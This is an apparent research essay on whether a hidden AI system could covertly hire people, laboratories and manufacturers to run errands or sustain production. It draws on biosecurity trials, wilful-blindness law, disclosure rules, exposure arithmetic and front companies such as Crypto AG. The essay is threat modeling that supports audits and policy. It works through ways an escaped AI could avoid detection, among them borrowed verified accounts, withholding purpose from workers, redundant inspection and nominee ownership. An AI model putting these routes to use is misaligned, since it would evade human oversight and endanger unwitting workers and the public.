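AI models can already use such laboratories with the owners' help. OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, announced in February 2026 that they had connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated equipment. The model designed experiments on making proteins, received the results and planned the next round, while people prepared and loaded the materials. The project didn't test whether the model could get an account, because both companies knew who the client was.

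Ginkgo launched a Cloud Lab for outside customers in March 2026. An AI agent called EstiMate lets scientists describe an experiment in plain language and get an immediate price, according to R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*. An AI client could presumably write such a description too, but receiving a price doesn't mean the order has been approved. R&D World also reports that only 1 percent of 300 industry leaders surveyed in spring 2026 said AI was delivering value at the laboratory bench.

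Nobody seems to have published a test of how well cloud laboratories identify their customers. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes these laboratories as a challenge for export controls because customers can use them remotely. Monrad and colleagues write that Sentinel Bio has only just started a program on contract and automated laboratories.

The number of true cloud laboratories is also in dispute. *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology* uses the 2024 framework's definition, which requires a laboratory to be highly automated, offer a wide range of equipment and take instructions through software. A laboratory with one robot and a web form would not qualify. If the essay is right, a hidden client would have few laboratories to choose from, and an investigator could examine all of them.

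### Machined parts and circuit boards

Online manufacturers ask less about the customer than about the product. To order 40 aluminum brackets for a robot arm, for example, a client uploads a design file to a service such as Xometry or Protolabs. Software checks whether a machine can cut the shape and calculates a price, often within minutes. If the part is difficult, an engineer may suggest changes. The client pays by card, a machinist makes the brackets, someone measures them against the drawing, and a courier delivers them. Ordering 3D-printed parts works in much the same way.

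Xometry passes much of its work to independent workshops, so the machinist may not know who designed the part. Even a machinist who knows the designer may be unable to tell what the part is for, because the same bracket could hold a camera on a farm robot or on a military drone.

The purpose of a circuit board is even harder for a manufacturer to determine. A company such as JLCPCB in China receives a drawing of the wiring and, if the client wants a finished board, a list of components to solder on. Its staff can test whether the connections work, but the board's function may depend on software that the client adds after delivery.

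Weapons and export laws depend more on the item, its destination and its use than on the customer's identity. In the United States, companies that make items on the government's munitions list must register with the State Department even if they never export anything, and a business that makes firearms needs a license. Sellers shipping abroad must find out whether the item requires an export license and whether the recipient is on a list of people and companies they may not supply. Manufacturers often ask customers to declare whether a design falls under these rules, and commonly refuse weapon parts in their terms of service.

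These measures work best against an obvious weapon or a known buyer, and do little to control the sale of an ordinary bracket to an unknown person in the same country. For most parts that is reasonable, because a bracket can do little harm by itself and checking every customer would burden thousands of honest small businesses. The same parts could help an AI system build something larger, but the system would still need people or robots to assemble them.

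### Law and voluntary practice in late 2026

| | United States | United Kingdom | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic DNA | Screening and customer checks for suppliers that serve federally funded life scientists, with full effect in October 2027; otherwise mostly voluntary | Government guidance from October 2024, which is voluntary | The European Commission proposed screening duties in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act |
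| Contract and cloud laboratories | Laws on dangerous pathogens and exports, but no general duty to verify customers | Laws on dangerous pathogens, genetic modification and exports, but no general duty to verify customers | Laws on biological safety, genetic modification and exports, but no general duty to verify customers |
| Machining, 3D printing and circuit boards | Laws on weapons, exports and sanctions; identity checks on ordinary customers are mostly voluntary | Laws on weapons, exports and sanctions; identity checks on ordinary customers are mostly voluntary | Laws on weapons, exports and sanctions; identity checks on ordinary customers are mostly voluntary |

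The European proposal won't bind anyone until the European Parliament and the member states agree on a text. American rules may affect foreign suppliers sooner. Hopkins (2026) suggests in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that companies elsewhere may adopt screening to keep their access to the American market. A supplier that doesn't depend on American buyers could still ignore the rules.

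Voluntary checks can still be strict. Many DNA suppliers belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members follow a common screening protocol. A laboratory may also turn away a client because it fears for its reputation or thinks it won't get paid. But a company that relies on its own judgment can lower its standards when business is slow, and outsiders may be unable to tell.

### Having the material and making it work

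Someone who receives a product may not be able to use it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this ability in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete a series of tasks that together model the production of a virus. Half, chosen at random, could use leading AI models and the internet, while the rest could use only the internet.

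The participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and chose materials from a list, so they did not have to get past any supplier. Even so, only 4 of the 77 people with AI models (5.2 percent) completed the core sequence, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6 percent).

So few people finished that the trial could not rule out a sizable benefit. The 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate with AI ran from about a quarter of the other group's rate to 2.6 times that rate. A trial would normally need about 430 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 5 to 10 percent. Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, though the data were also consistent with no benefit.

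The models date from mid-2025 and were partly responsible for the failure. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined one task that 12 people in the AI group had completed. The original analysis suggested that 56 people in the group had chosen suitable materials, which would put the success rate for the practical work at only 21 percent. The participants' notebooks showed that just 29 had used a combination of materials and a method that could have worked, so the rate could have been as high as 41 percent. Many of the others had received bad advice from the models. The paper found that 2026 models no longer made several of these mistakes, but nobody appears to have repeated the full trial with them.

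Experts disagree about how much the remaining difficulty protects anyone. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist at the University of Michigan, said in the Hindustan Times article *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that making a virus is not as simple as putting genetic material into cells. An experimenter has to work out why one attempt failed and how to fix the next, a skill that can't be learned from textbooks alone. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on people's inexperience as a safeguard.

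Both could be right, since most novices may fail while a few succeed. A safeguard that stops 19 people in 20 is not very reassuring if one success would be catastrophic. But each person in the trial had a laboratory and free materials for eight weeks, which a stranger hired through an app would not have.

The trial also offers some incidental evidence about whether people stay at a job. Of the 153 participants, 128 attended at least 35 of the 39 four-hour sessions. They knew who was running the study and that it was supervised. It is unknown whether as many would keep coming for an employer they could not identify.

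### One order and one helper

The view that a few decisive jobs would be enough depends more on laboratory work than on any other work a hidden client might buy. Yudkowsky's scenario requires only one order and one person to mix what arrives, so high turnover would not matter. If suppliers and laboratories fill orders from clients they cannot identify, a hidden client can already buy most of the labor in the scenario.

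The person who does the mixing is a weaker point in the plan than Yudkowsky's brief description suggests. A helper who understands little about the work is unlikely to do it well. The participants in Hong and colleagues' trial had to plan the work themselves, whereas an AI system that could see the bench might guide a helper more closely. The AI system might also do better to pay a contract laboratory, whose staff would need less guidance. But those staff would be more likely to realize what they were making, and the laboratory could refuse the job.

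The client still needs a design. If the design does not work, a laboratory can follow the client's instructions exactly and still produce nothing useful.

### An audit of suppliers and laboratories

An audit could establish how much proof of identity these companies require in practice. An independent team would place the same harmless orders with a random sample of DNA suppliers, contract laboratories and online manufacturers, and with every cloud laboratory it could find. As in an audit of gig platforms, the team would not warn the companies' staff, and only some of the test clients would be affiliated with a verified institution.

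For each order, the auditors would record whether the company accepted it, who reviewed it and what they asked. They would also need to compare the test clients with ordinary new customers. Otherwise, a company that turned away half of all small firms to focus on more profitable work might appear to be screening for suspicious orders.

NIST or another authorized body should run a separate test, under secure conditions, of whether DNA suppliers recognize dangerous sequences. It could publish the overall success rate without naming the suppliers that failed, so that no one could use the results to find them.

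If nearly all laboratories and DNA suppliers refused clients without a verified institution, an AI system would first need a person or organization willing to let it order under their name. Those who expect hiring to be easy would then have to explain how it could find such a sponsor without revealing too much. If most companies accepted such clients, doubters could no longer rely on identity checks, and their case that an AI system couldn't get the few decisive jobs done would depend on how hard the design and lab work are.

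## Whether the law makes workers and platforms ask questions

A person hired for an errand usually commits no crime by failing to ask what it is for. For most serious offenses, prosecutors must prove what the accused knew or intended as well as what they did. Someone who carries a box of stolen phones but honestly believes it holds books is not guilty of handling stolen goods. However, courts sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge, so workers cannot always protect themselves by finding out as little as possible.

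### Innocent agents

In a sixteenth-century English case that Krook recounts, a man named Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple. She ate part of it and handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murdering the child but did not convict his wife, who was an innocent agent because she had not known about the poison.

*Secondary Liability In The Criminal Law* explains that under English law, a person who uses an innocent agent is the principal, or main offender, rather than an accessory. *Accomplice Liability* describes the same rule in American common law. In Australia, prosecutors do not have to prove that the agent was innocent, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Innocent agency*, so an organizer cannot escape liability by showing that the worker knew more than it seemed.

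A worker who knowingly helps with a crime can be guilty as an accessory. Under Britain's Serious Crime Act 2007, encouraging or assisting a crime is an offense even if no one commits it. Someone who supplies a torch for a burglary, knowing what it is for, can therefore be guilty even if the burglary never happens. Krook suggests that accessories normally escape liability if the planned crime doesn't take place, but this is only the older common-law rule.

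### When avoiding the truth counts as knowing it

The leading American test of wilful blindness comes from a dispute about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, bought a fryer made by the French firm SEB in Hong Kong, where it carried no US patent markings, and copied it. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to look for patents but did not tell him about the copying. The US Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A* (2011) held that Pentalpha had blinded itself to SEB's patent, and set out two requirements:

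1. The defendant must believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists.
2. The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

A reckless person merely knows of a substantial and unjustified risk, while a negligent person should have known of the risk but did not.

Global-Tech was a civil case, but the court took the doctrine from criminal law. The Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) noted that the test could apply to every federal crime that requires knowledge. A commentary published by Thomson Reuters (2011) considers the second requirement particularly important. That requirement matters for gig workers because someone who feels uneasy but carries on has not obviously taken deliberate action.

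In one of the best-known cases, an appeals court in 1976 upheld the conviction of a man named Jewell, who had accepted $100 to drive a car containing about 100 pounds of marijuana into the United States for a stranger. There was evidence that he knew the car had a secret compartment but avoided finding out what was in it. In a 1993 case about a suitcase courier, reproduced by the Vermont Legislature (2024), another court explained that a defendant can rebut the inference that she knew about the drugs by persuading the jury that she actually believed there were none. A sincere belief can therefore be a defense even if it was foolish.

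Justice Anthony Kennedy objected in his Global-Tech dissent that "willful blindness is not knowledge". *The Supreme Court’s Willful Blindness Doctrine* (Walsh, 2011) warned that the decision could lead to wrongful convictions. A deceived worker would have reason to worry, because jurors who know how an errand ended may overestimate how suspicious it looked at the start.

### One errand in three versions

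Suppose Nadia accepts a job through an app to collect a sealed box from a locker and leave it in a garage. The box contains stolen phones.

In the first version, the job pays $30 and nothing about it seems odd. Nadia is an innocent agent, and the law does not require her to investigate.

In the second version, the client offers Nadia $400 and tells her to give a false name if anyone asks. She tells a friend that the box is almost certainly stolen. When the client offers to send a list of the contents, she asks not to see it. She has probably met both parts of the Global-Tech test. If she had thought there was a one-in-ten chance that something was wrong and asked nothing, she might have been reckless, but recklessness would not be enough for a crime that requires knowledge.

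In the third version, the client tells her the phones are stolen and she delivers them anyway. She is guilty even if she doesn't know who the client is. This is also true if the client is an AI system, because a court can convict a worker even when it cannot convict whoever gave the instructions.

Some laws don't require knowledge. British money-laundering law, for example, covers people who only suspect that the money or goods they are moving come from crime. Nadia's one-in-ten suspicion could therefore put her at greater legal risk in London than in New York.

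### What happens to mules and laptop hosts

Police do not arrest most of the money mules they identify. In the European campaigns of 2021 to 2023, they made about 9 to 28 arrests for every hundred mules identified, depending on the year, and some of those arrested may have been organizers.

American agencies have sent warning letters to thousands of mules and prosecuted far fewer. The letters explain that the recipient has been moving the proceeds of fraud and could face charges for continuing. This gives an unwitting mule a chance to stop, and makes it much harder to claim ignorance later for anyone who doesn't.

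Banks can close a mule's account without going to court, and in Britain they may also record the case with Cifas, where it normally stays on file for six years. A bank doesn't have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the customer knew about the fraud, so a deceived mule may lose access to banking without being charged with a crime.

Courts have been much harsher on people who hosted North Korean workers' laptops, sentencing Christina Chapman, Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang to between seven and a half and nine years in prison each. Chapman's fees from the scheme came to about $1,700 for each month of her sentence. All three knew they were helping with a fraud, so their cases do not show how a court would treat a host who thought the work was lawful. The sentences may deter people who already suspect something is wrong, but a host who believes the job is ordinary computer support has no reason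 to think such sentences are relevant.

### Krook's responsibility gap

The rule on innocent agents assumes that somebody guilty is directing them. Krook argues that this can fail when an AI agent does the hiring, because the law does not treat an AI system as a person who can form a criminal intent. He introduces three scenarios:

1. A user gives an AI agent a lawful goal, and the agent commits a crime to achieve it.
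2. The user is anonymous, so nobody can establish what they intended.
3. A user directs a team of agents, which hire people, and responsibility is spread among so many participants that it is hard to assign.

He then adds two more, one in which a user wants a crime committed and one in which a group of users share control. For each of the five, he considers whether the user, the AI agent, the developer and the worker would be liable. Of the 20 answers, one is a clear yes, nine are no, and ten depend on matters such as knowledge or negligence.

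This count makes the gap look larger than it is, since five of the nine are for the AI agent, which cannot be liable in any scenario. The lawful-goal scenario is the most serious, because Krook finds neither the user nor the developer liable. If the worker was also deceived, nobody is guilty. An anonymous user is a different problem, because the law can convict them if the police can find them and prove intent. Krook warns that the police may have a strong incentive to blame the worker, who could be the only person they can identify.

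English law may be slightly less strict on users than he suggests. He writes that someone who joins in planning one crime can be responsible for a further crime they foresaw as possible. The UK Supreme Court changed that rule in *Jogee* (2016), and foresight is now only evidence of intent. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Secondary Liability* discusses the case.

JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to find out everything about someone's daily routine. The agent splits the work among strangers, each of whom reports one harmless-looking fact. A user who meant to stalk the person could be guilty. But if the agent turned a broad request into an unlawful instruction that the user never saw, the user may lack the necessary intent.

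Krook wants to close the gap by making more of the people involved liable:

- **Users** would be strictly liable, meaning guilty without proof of knowledge or intent, for risks that are common knowledge. Knowingly bypassing an AI system's safeguards would be a crime. He compares such users to the keeper of a dangerous animal.
- **Developers** would be liable for harm to society as a whole, much as chemical manufacturers are for pollution. Courts could also infer a company's state of mind from its policies and systems, as they can in Australia, without having to find one guilty employee.
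- **Workers** would be strictly liable for common-knowledge risks, according to his introduction and conclusion. His section on workers makes a milder proposal, a duty to take reasonable care when dealing with AI agents.

He rejects punishing AI systems themselves, partly because a user could simply open a new chat and commit the same crime again.

The proposals for users would do little about an AI system acting without a user. Strict liability for developers has a better chance of working in that case, because the developer might still be identifiable. But a court would have to decide how far a company remains responsible for a model that other people have copied and altered.

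### Strict liability for workers

Strict liability would give workers a reason to ask questions, but perhaps not a strong one. Suppose one errand in 10,000 is part of a crime, police catch half of the workers involved, and a conviction costs a worker the equivalent of $50,000. The expected cost is then $2.50 per errand. If asking questions exposed half of the criminal errands, it would save the worker an average of $1.25 per errand, which someone paid $20 an hour earns in just under four minutes.

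A heavier penalty would make it worth asking more questions, but it would also punish people who asked and believed a convincing lie. Many could not afford the penalty, and some would never have heard of the rule, just as some people do not know that muling is illegal.

Strict liability could even help a hidden employer. Under current law, a worker who discovers the truth after finishing a job has committed no crime and can go to the police. Under strict liability, that worker would already be guilty, so staying quiet would be safer, and investigators would lose one of their best sources of information.

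A duty of reasonable care would be fairer, because a worker who had asked sensible questions would have a defense. It would work best against clients who had no good answers. But an AI system could easily invent a plausible purpose for every job, though its answers would leave a written record that investigators could later compare.

### Laws that require an AI to identify itself

Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. Providers are the organizations that develop AI systems and put them on the market or into service under their own name. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

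Article 50 appears to cover an AI client that exchanges messages with a worker, though it does not single out hiring. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply it to agents that negotiate or conclude contracts. The agent must identify itself by the first interaction, and a line in the terms and conditions is not enough. An agent in the EU that waited for applicants to ask, as Luna sometimes did in San Francisco, would therefore not comply.

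The Commission also wants agents to disclose the person they are acting for, which would give a worker much more information than the label "AI". But its guidelines are not binding, and Article 50 requires only that people know they are dealing with an AI. A client can also avoid the duty by having a human intermediary speak to the worker, because Article 50 covers only direct interaction. Separate EU duties to inform people about high-risk AI systems, which include many recruitment tools, have not yet taken effect.

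American rules are narrower. Since 2019, California has banned people from using bots to mislead others about the bots' artificial identity in order to influence a vote or a commercial sale. A freelancer sells a service, so the ban might cover some gig work, but it was not written with AI employers in mind. New York City requires employers to tell job candidates about certain automated hiring tools, but that notice doesn't reveal whether the employer is an AI.

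A hidden employer would ignore these duties, and disclosure by other AI clients could make it harder to notice. Suppose 100 of a platform's 1,000 clients are AI systems. If none disclose this, any given client has a 10 percent chance of being an AI. If 99 disclose it and one does not, only one of the 901 unlabeled clients is an AI, so a worker would have little reason to suspect it.

The duties could still help if the hidden employer runs on a commercial model whose developer has made disclosure hard to switch off. They could also give a platform grounds to close an account as soon as it discovers an undeclared AI, without proving that the AI's jobs were harmful.

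### Duties on platforms and payment firms

The AI Act does not make online platforms responsible if they only pass on AI-generated content from others, though the Commission encourages them to keep any labels. A marketplace that only displays an AI client's advertisement may therefore have no duty under Article 50 to tell workers that the client is an AI.

Other EU rules focus on identifying workers. The Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to check the identity of traders who sell to consumers, and on a gig platform the trader is usually the worker. Tax rules also require platforms to collect details about people who earn money through them. Lawmakers could add a similar duty to verify clients and record who controls each account.

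The EU's digital identity wallets, which the Commission's guidelines mention, can store electronic proof of an AI agent's identity and what it has permission to do. A platform could require this proof before an agent posted its first job, instead of taking the agent's word. It would still need another way to catch an agent that pretended to be human.

Payment firms can stop a client before any worker has to judge an errand. JURIST's commentator found ordinary card and bank transfers on RentAHuman's payment page, although Krook described the site as relying on cryptocurrency. While registering from Iran, the commentator also learned that the site's paid jobs were not available there. A single automatic check had excluded him from every job because of his country, without considering anything he had done. Strict checks on clients could similarly shut out honest people with few documents.

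A platform or payment firm can compare hundreds of jobs, while each worker sees only one. Such a company is also easier to find and fine than an escaped AI system. If it had to compensate victims whenever it could not identify the client, it would have a financial reason to investigate, as banks do with money mules.

Such checks would not stop a client who had borrowed someone else's verified account, but they would force the AI system to find a person willing to lend one. That person would have much more reason to be suspicious than someone delivering a box, and would find it harder to claim to be an innocent agent.

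## Whether many small jobs add up to sustained production

Someone who lends an AI system a bank account may help it pay for an errand. Keeping a power station running for years is much harder, because the system has to keep every post filled without being exposed, and the workers have to do their jobs well enough to keep the machines going. The main disagreement about deceived labor is whether it could sustain this kind of production and so substitute for self-sufficiency. Simple calculations show what each side has to assume.

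### Replacing workers who leave

Suppose an employer has *N* posts, each worker lasts *L* days, and a new worker takes over at once. The number of hires it needs each year is

365*N* / *L*

With 1,000 posts and workers who last 30 days, about as long as reshipping mules, that comes to about 12,200.

If each worker stays *L* days and needs *T* days to learn the job, the employer gets only *L* − *T* useful days from them, and keeping *N* posts productive for a year takes 365*N* / (*L* − *T*) hires. For 1,000 posts and workers who stay 30 days, ten days of training raises the number of hires to 18,250. If the job takes 30 days to learn, those workers leave before doing any useful work, however many the employer hires. Covering a single post around the clock also takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each.

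Large projects can survive heavy turnover. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, reports that the American atomic bomb program had 125,310 workers at its peak in 1944 but had hired about 610,000 by the end of 1946. The table applies the turnover he gives for the program's two largest sites, Hanford and Oak Ridge, to a workforce of 1,000. The average stays assume that people left at a steady rate.

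| Workforce | Monthly turnover | Average stay | Hires a year for 1,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers who last 30 days | About 100% | 1 month | 12,200 |
| Hanford construction | 20% | 5 months | 2,400 |
| Oak Ridge construction | 17% | 6 months | 2,040 |
| Oak Ridge operations | 6.6% | 15 months | 790 |

Most of the people at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, did not know what they were making. They included the "Calutron Girls", young women who monitored the machines that finished enriching the uranium, according to the National Park Service's *People of Oak Ridge*. Robert Kupp, an engineer there, recalls in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Life at Oak Ridge* that "very few of the people here knew that we were working on a bomb".

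Oak Ridge is strong evidence that people can run a complicated plant without knowing its purpose. But the workers there knew they were doing war work for their own government, and they had supervisors on site. Managers had fired a little over 40 percent of the people who left Oak Ridge's operations staff. In construction at Hanford, about three-quarters of dismissals were for chronic absenteeism, a problem that Luna, the AI shop manager, could not handle without help.

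### How exposure grows with hiring

As with separate jobs, the risk of exposure builds up with each new hire. If every hire has an independent chance *q* of making a report that stops the operation, the chance that it is still running after *H* hires is

(1 − *q*)ᴴ

If each worker has a 0.1 percent chance (*q*) of exposing the employer, an employer that needs 20 people has a 98 percent chance of escaping exposure, and one that needs 12,200 has a chance of about one in 200,000. To have an even chance of going a year unexposed with 12,200 hires, an employer would need *q* to be below about one in 17,600. If its turnover matched that of Oak Ridge's operations staff, a *q* of one in 1,140 would be low enough.

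Nobody knows what *q* is. It combines the chance that a worker reports the employer with the chance that the report ends the operation, and the second chance can be tiny. Task scams continued despite an estimated 20,000 reports in six months. If 5 percent of the 12,200 workers made a report, the employer would still have at least an even chance of lasting the year if no more than about one report in 880 ended the operation.

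SWAT USA Drop, the Russian reshipping service, suggests that *q* can be lower still. If it kept about 1,200 mules and replaced them monthly for ten years, it hired more than 140,000 people. To have even a 50 percent chance of surviving that many hires, it would have needed a *q* of about one in 200,000. But SWAT may have been unusually lucky, and it had advantages that a factory lacks. It operated from Russia under changing names, and a mule who went to the police could tell them little more than where the parcels were going, whereas a worker who reported a power station could give them its address.

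Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, uses a similar formula for people who know a secret and are trying to keep it. If *N* people each have a chance *p* of exposing it in any year, he puts the chance of exposure within *t* years at

1 − exp(−*t*(1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ))

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance program, the FBI's use of unsound forensic tests, and the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials withheld penicillin from men with syphilis. The estimates range from about four to 245 in a million. A secret shared by 1,000 people would take about 170 years to reach an even chance of exposure at the lowest estimate and about three years at the highest.

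The true range could be wider. Grimes assumed that all 30,000 NSA employees knew about PRISM, which makes them look better at keeping secrets than they probably were. But he could study only secrets that came out, and people may have kept others much longer. His formula also overestimates how well very large groups keep secrets, since it gives even a group of millions a 37 percent chance of keeping one for the first year. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) changed the equations for groups whose size varies, but not for groups of constant size.

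A later paper using the same model, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, describes exposure as "memoryless", meaning the risk is no higher in the tenth year than in the first. That seems optimistic for a hidden employer, whose workers may gradually become more suspicious. But an AI system could do better than Grimes's conspirators in one respect, because his formula counts only people who know the secret, and the system might tell nobody. It could still be exposed by what workers noticed or outsiders discovered, which the model doesn't cover.

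### Getting good results from unreliable workers

Suppose each worker has a 60 percent chance of doing a job properly. If the client hires three people independently for the same job, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94 percent. That may be good enough for an errand, but a project with 50 such steps, all of which must go right, has less than a 4 percent chance of success.

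Even this assumes that the client can tell which of the three did the job properly. It might do better to inspect each job and order it again if it fails. If an inspector approves all good work but misses a share *m* of bad work, and *s* is the chance that a worker succeeds, then the chance that an approved job is actually good is

*s* / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*m*)

The table uses the same 60 percent success rate and assumes that the inspectors make their mistakes independently.

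| Method | Chance that one step is right | Chance that all 50 are right |
|---|---|---|
| One worker, no inspection | 60% | About one in 120 billion |
| Three workers, with the client always recognizing good work | 93.6% | 3.7% |
| Repeat until one inspector approves, missing 10% of bad work | 93.8% | 4.0% |
| Repeat until two such inspectors approve | 99.3% | 72% |
| Repeat until three such inspectors approve | 99.9% | 97% |

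With a second inspector, a project that would almost certainly fail would probably succeed. Finishing the 50 steps would take about 83 attempts and 136 inspections. If a different person did each attempt and each inspection, the client would need about 219 hires. At a *q* of 0.1 percent, the client would have about an 80 percent chance of escaping exposure.

Both assumptions behind the 72 percent are open to doubt. Two inspectors with the same gap in their knowledge will miss the same faults, so the second may add very little. A client also cannot always repeat a failed job. A photographer can go back to a house the next day, but a technician who wires a transformer wrongly may destroy it. The client could improve its chances by rehiring people who did well, though they would then see more of the project.

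### Flash organizations

Real projects are harder than this because the client often cannot list the steps in advance. In *Flash Organizations*, Valentine, Retelny and colleagues (2017) tested whether strangers hired through Upwork could handle such projects. They first gave workers a fixed sequence of tasks, but these projects kept failing because nobody could plan everything at the start.

They then built Foundry, software that organized the workers into teams with managers. Any worker could propose a change to the plan, such as a new task or an extra team member, but someone higher up had to approve it. Upwork freelancers qualified by completing a test task that took one to three hours. When a job opened, Foundry emailed everyone with the right skills and offered the job to the first person to respond, who had ten minutes to decide.

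Three leaders from outside the research team each received a budget and six weeks. A medical student wanted an app for ambulance crews to send injury reports to a hospital. A group of game makers wanted a storytelling card game, and an employee of the consulting firm Accenture wanted a website for planning workshops with clients.

All three projects finished in time, and outside experts rated the products acceptable. The projects used 93 workers, who completed 639 tasks in 3,261 hours. They cost $89,445, or about $27 per hour of work. Automatic hiring took a median of 13.7 minutes, compared with 15 hours when leaders chose someone themselves.

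The teams also coped with surprises. When a programmer on the workshop website had a family emergency, the leader used Foundry to look for others with the same skills. The medical student could not find anyone on Upwork who knew American medical privacy law, so he hired a security engineer in Egypt to learn it. A client able to adapt like this would not need a complete plan before hiring.

But the workers did much of the planning. Of 566 changes to the plans, team leads proposed 68.2 percent. The paper's text attributes 22.4 percent to ordinary workers and 9.4 percent to the project leaders, while its breakdown by project implies that these two figures are swapped. Either way, more than three-quarters of the changes came from people below the project leader. These people had learned through Foundry what the organization was for and how their work fitted in. A hidden employer that withheld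 this information would lose many of their suggestions, unless it gave them a false purpose close enough to the real work for them to plan from.

The experiment didn't test rapid turnover either, because leaders often rehired the same people for new tasks to save time on introductions. It also had no comparison group. Three successes in three attempts are consistent, at the 95 percent confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 37 percent. Valentine and colleagues acknowledge that strangers work together less well than teams who have worked together before, and that their method may suit new projects better than work requiring years of expertise. Almost all the work was digital, and the leaders could explain what they wanted.

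Few companies may be willing to use collaborative crowdwork. *Cooperation in the Gig Economy* (2023), a study of Upwork freelancers, suggests that it may not spread widely despite several successful demonstrations. According to *Understanding the Factors Influencing Self-Managed Enterprises of Crowdworkers* (2024), small organizations with full-time, salaried staff have gradually replaced individuals who did small crowdwork tasks in their spare time. This could help a hidden client, which could hire one of these organizations and leave turnover to its managers.

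### What a power station or chip plant needs

A large power station needs a trained crew on every shift. Some operators must hold licenses, particularly at nuclear plants, and visiting contractors normally need permission and safety training before they can touch the equipment.

The station also needs people to notice when a part is wearing out and someone to order the replacement in time. Large transformers are usually made to order and can take a year or more to arrive. An experienced engineer may remember how a pump sounded before it last failed. A series of people who each stay for 30 days would have to rely on records and sensors instead. An AI manager could keep everything they reported, but the reports might leave out a warning sign that it hadn't told them to look for.

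Lee thinks chip plants have already automated much of their routine work, so they need people largely because machines sometimes need fixing. He points out in his debate with Cotra that this means having someone with very specific knowledge on the night shift. A client that had to find a new specialist after each breakdown could leave an expensive machine idle for weeks.

The effect of turnover also depends on how many people an AI population would need. Cotra's 1,000 unskilled workers would require about 12,200 hires a year if each stayed 30 days. If Lee is right that the number is in the tens of millions, ten million workers would require about 122 million hires a year at the same turnover, or about eight million at Oak Ridge's operating turnover. It might be possible to conceal a workforce of 1,000, but one of ten million would be as large as the workforce of a sizable country.

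An AI system would also need to know that its workers could do the job before it relied on them. AI Impacts argues that it would have to test whether it could run its whole supply chain, and that people would notice it making chips or maintaining its own power grid more easily than they would notice it lying about its goals. Cotra suggests in Planned Obsolescence that people could watch for AI systems taking steps toward self-sufficiency. Such steps would be harder to spot if the system bought electricity from existing power stations.

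### A company with ordinary staff

The turnover calculation is very different for a front company that offers steady jobs. If it has 1,000 employees who stay for ten years on average, it needs only 100 hires a year once every post is filled. If *q* is 0.1 percent per hire, it then has a 90 percent chance of avoiding exposure each year. Its chance of hiring the first 1,000 people without being exposed is only 37 percent.

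This assumes that the risk comes mainly from hiring. If it comes from what people notice over the years, as in Grimes's model, a company with 1,000 long-serving employees is no safer than one that constantly replaces them. It could be less safe, because experienced staff are better at recognizing when something makes no sense.

Even a skilled employee who discovers the truth about an employer does not always end the operation. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned the encryption company Crypto AG. The News International's *The intelligence coup of the century-6* reports that Peter Frutiger, an engineer there, had long suspected the company was working with German intelligence. On trips to Syria to deal with complaints, he apparently fixed the weaknesses in its machines without permission. The chief executive, who knew the secret, fired him in 1977 after American codebreakers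 complained that they could no longer read Syrian messages. The CIA was furious that the company had not kept Frutiger on the payroll to keep him quiet, but the secret survived for decades afterward.

A front company also has to satisfy people outside it. The requirements vary by country, but the table shows what they commonly include.

| Who asks | What the company normally has to show | What may remain hidden |
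|---|---|---|
| Bank | The identities of its directors and main owners, where its money comes from and what payments to expect | Who tells the directors what to do |
| Company register | Its directors and address and, in many countries, its main owners | The person behind a nominee or foreign company |
| Tax office | Its income, costs, wages and the tax it owes | Why the owner wants the business |
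| Auditor, usually only for larger companies | Evidence that its money, stock and sales are real, and its dealings with related companies | Facts that its managers do not know or conceal |
| Safety or energy regulator | Permits, maintenance records and qualified people in charge | Who ultimately benefits from the work |

A company with real products and customers can answer most of these questions truthfully. Ownership is the difficult one, because an AI system cannot legally own shares. Banks often look for anyone who owns at least a quarter of a company, but in many countries they may record a senior manager if they can't identify such a person. That manager could give their real name and honestly believe that the company belonged to investors abroad.

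Crypto AG's owners hid behind other companies. According to Zug4You (2020), a local news site, all its shares belonged from January 2002 to a holding company, which was owned by a mailbox company at a law firm in Vaduz, Liechtenstein. The Daily Herald reports that Liechtenstein's laws kept the shareholders' names secret even after Crypto AG was broken up in 2018. The Crypto Museum lists an accounting firm and a Liechtenstein law firm among the organizations involved in the operation.

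Swiss federal police tried to find out who owned Crypto AG in 1994 and 1995 but had to stop without an answer. *The report of a Swiss investigation into the case of Crypto AG* (2020), a translated summary of a parliamentary inquiry, explains that Switzerland's foreign intelligence service had known who the owners were since 1993 and did not tell political leaders. The inquiry found no evidence that the government had improperly influenced the police. Many countries have since tightened their rules on identifying owners, so this arrangement might be harder for an AI system to copy.

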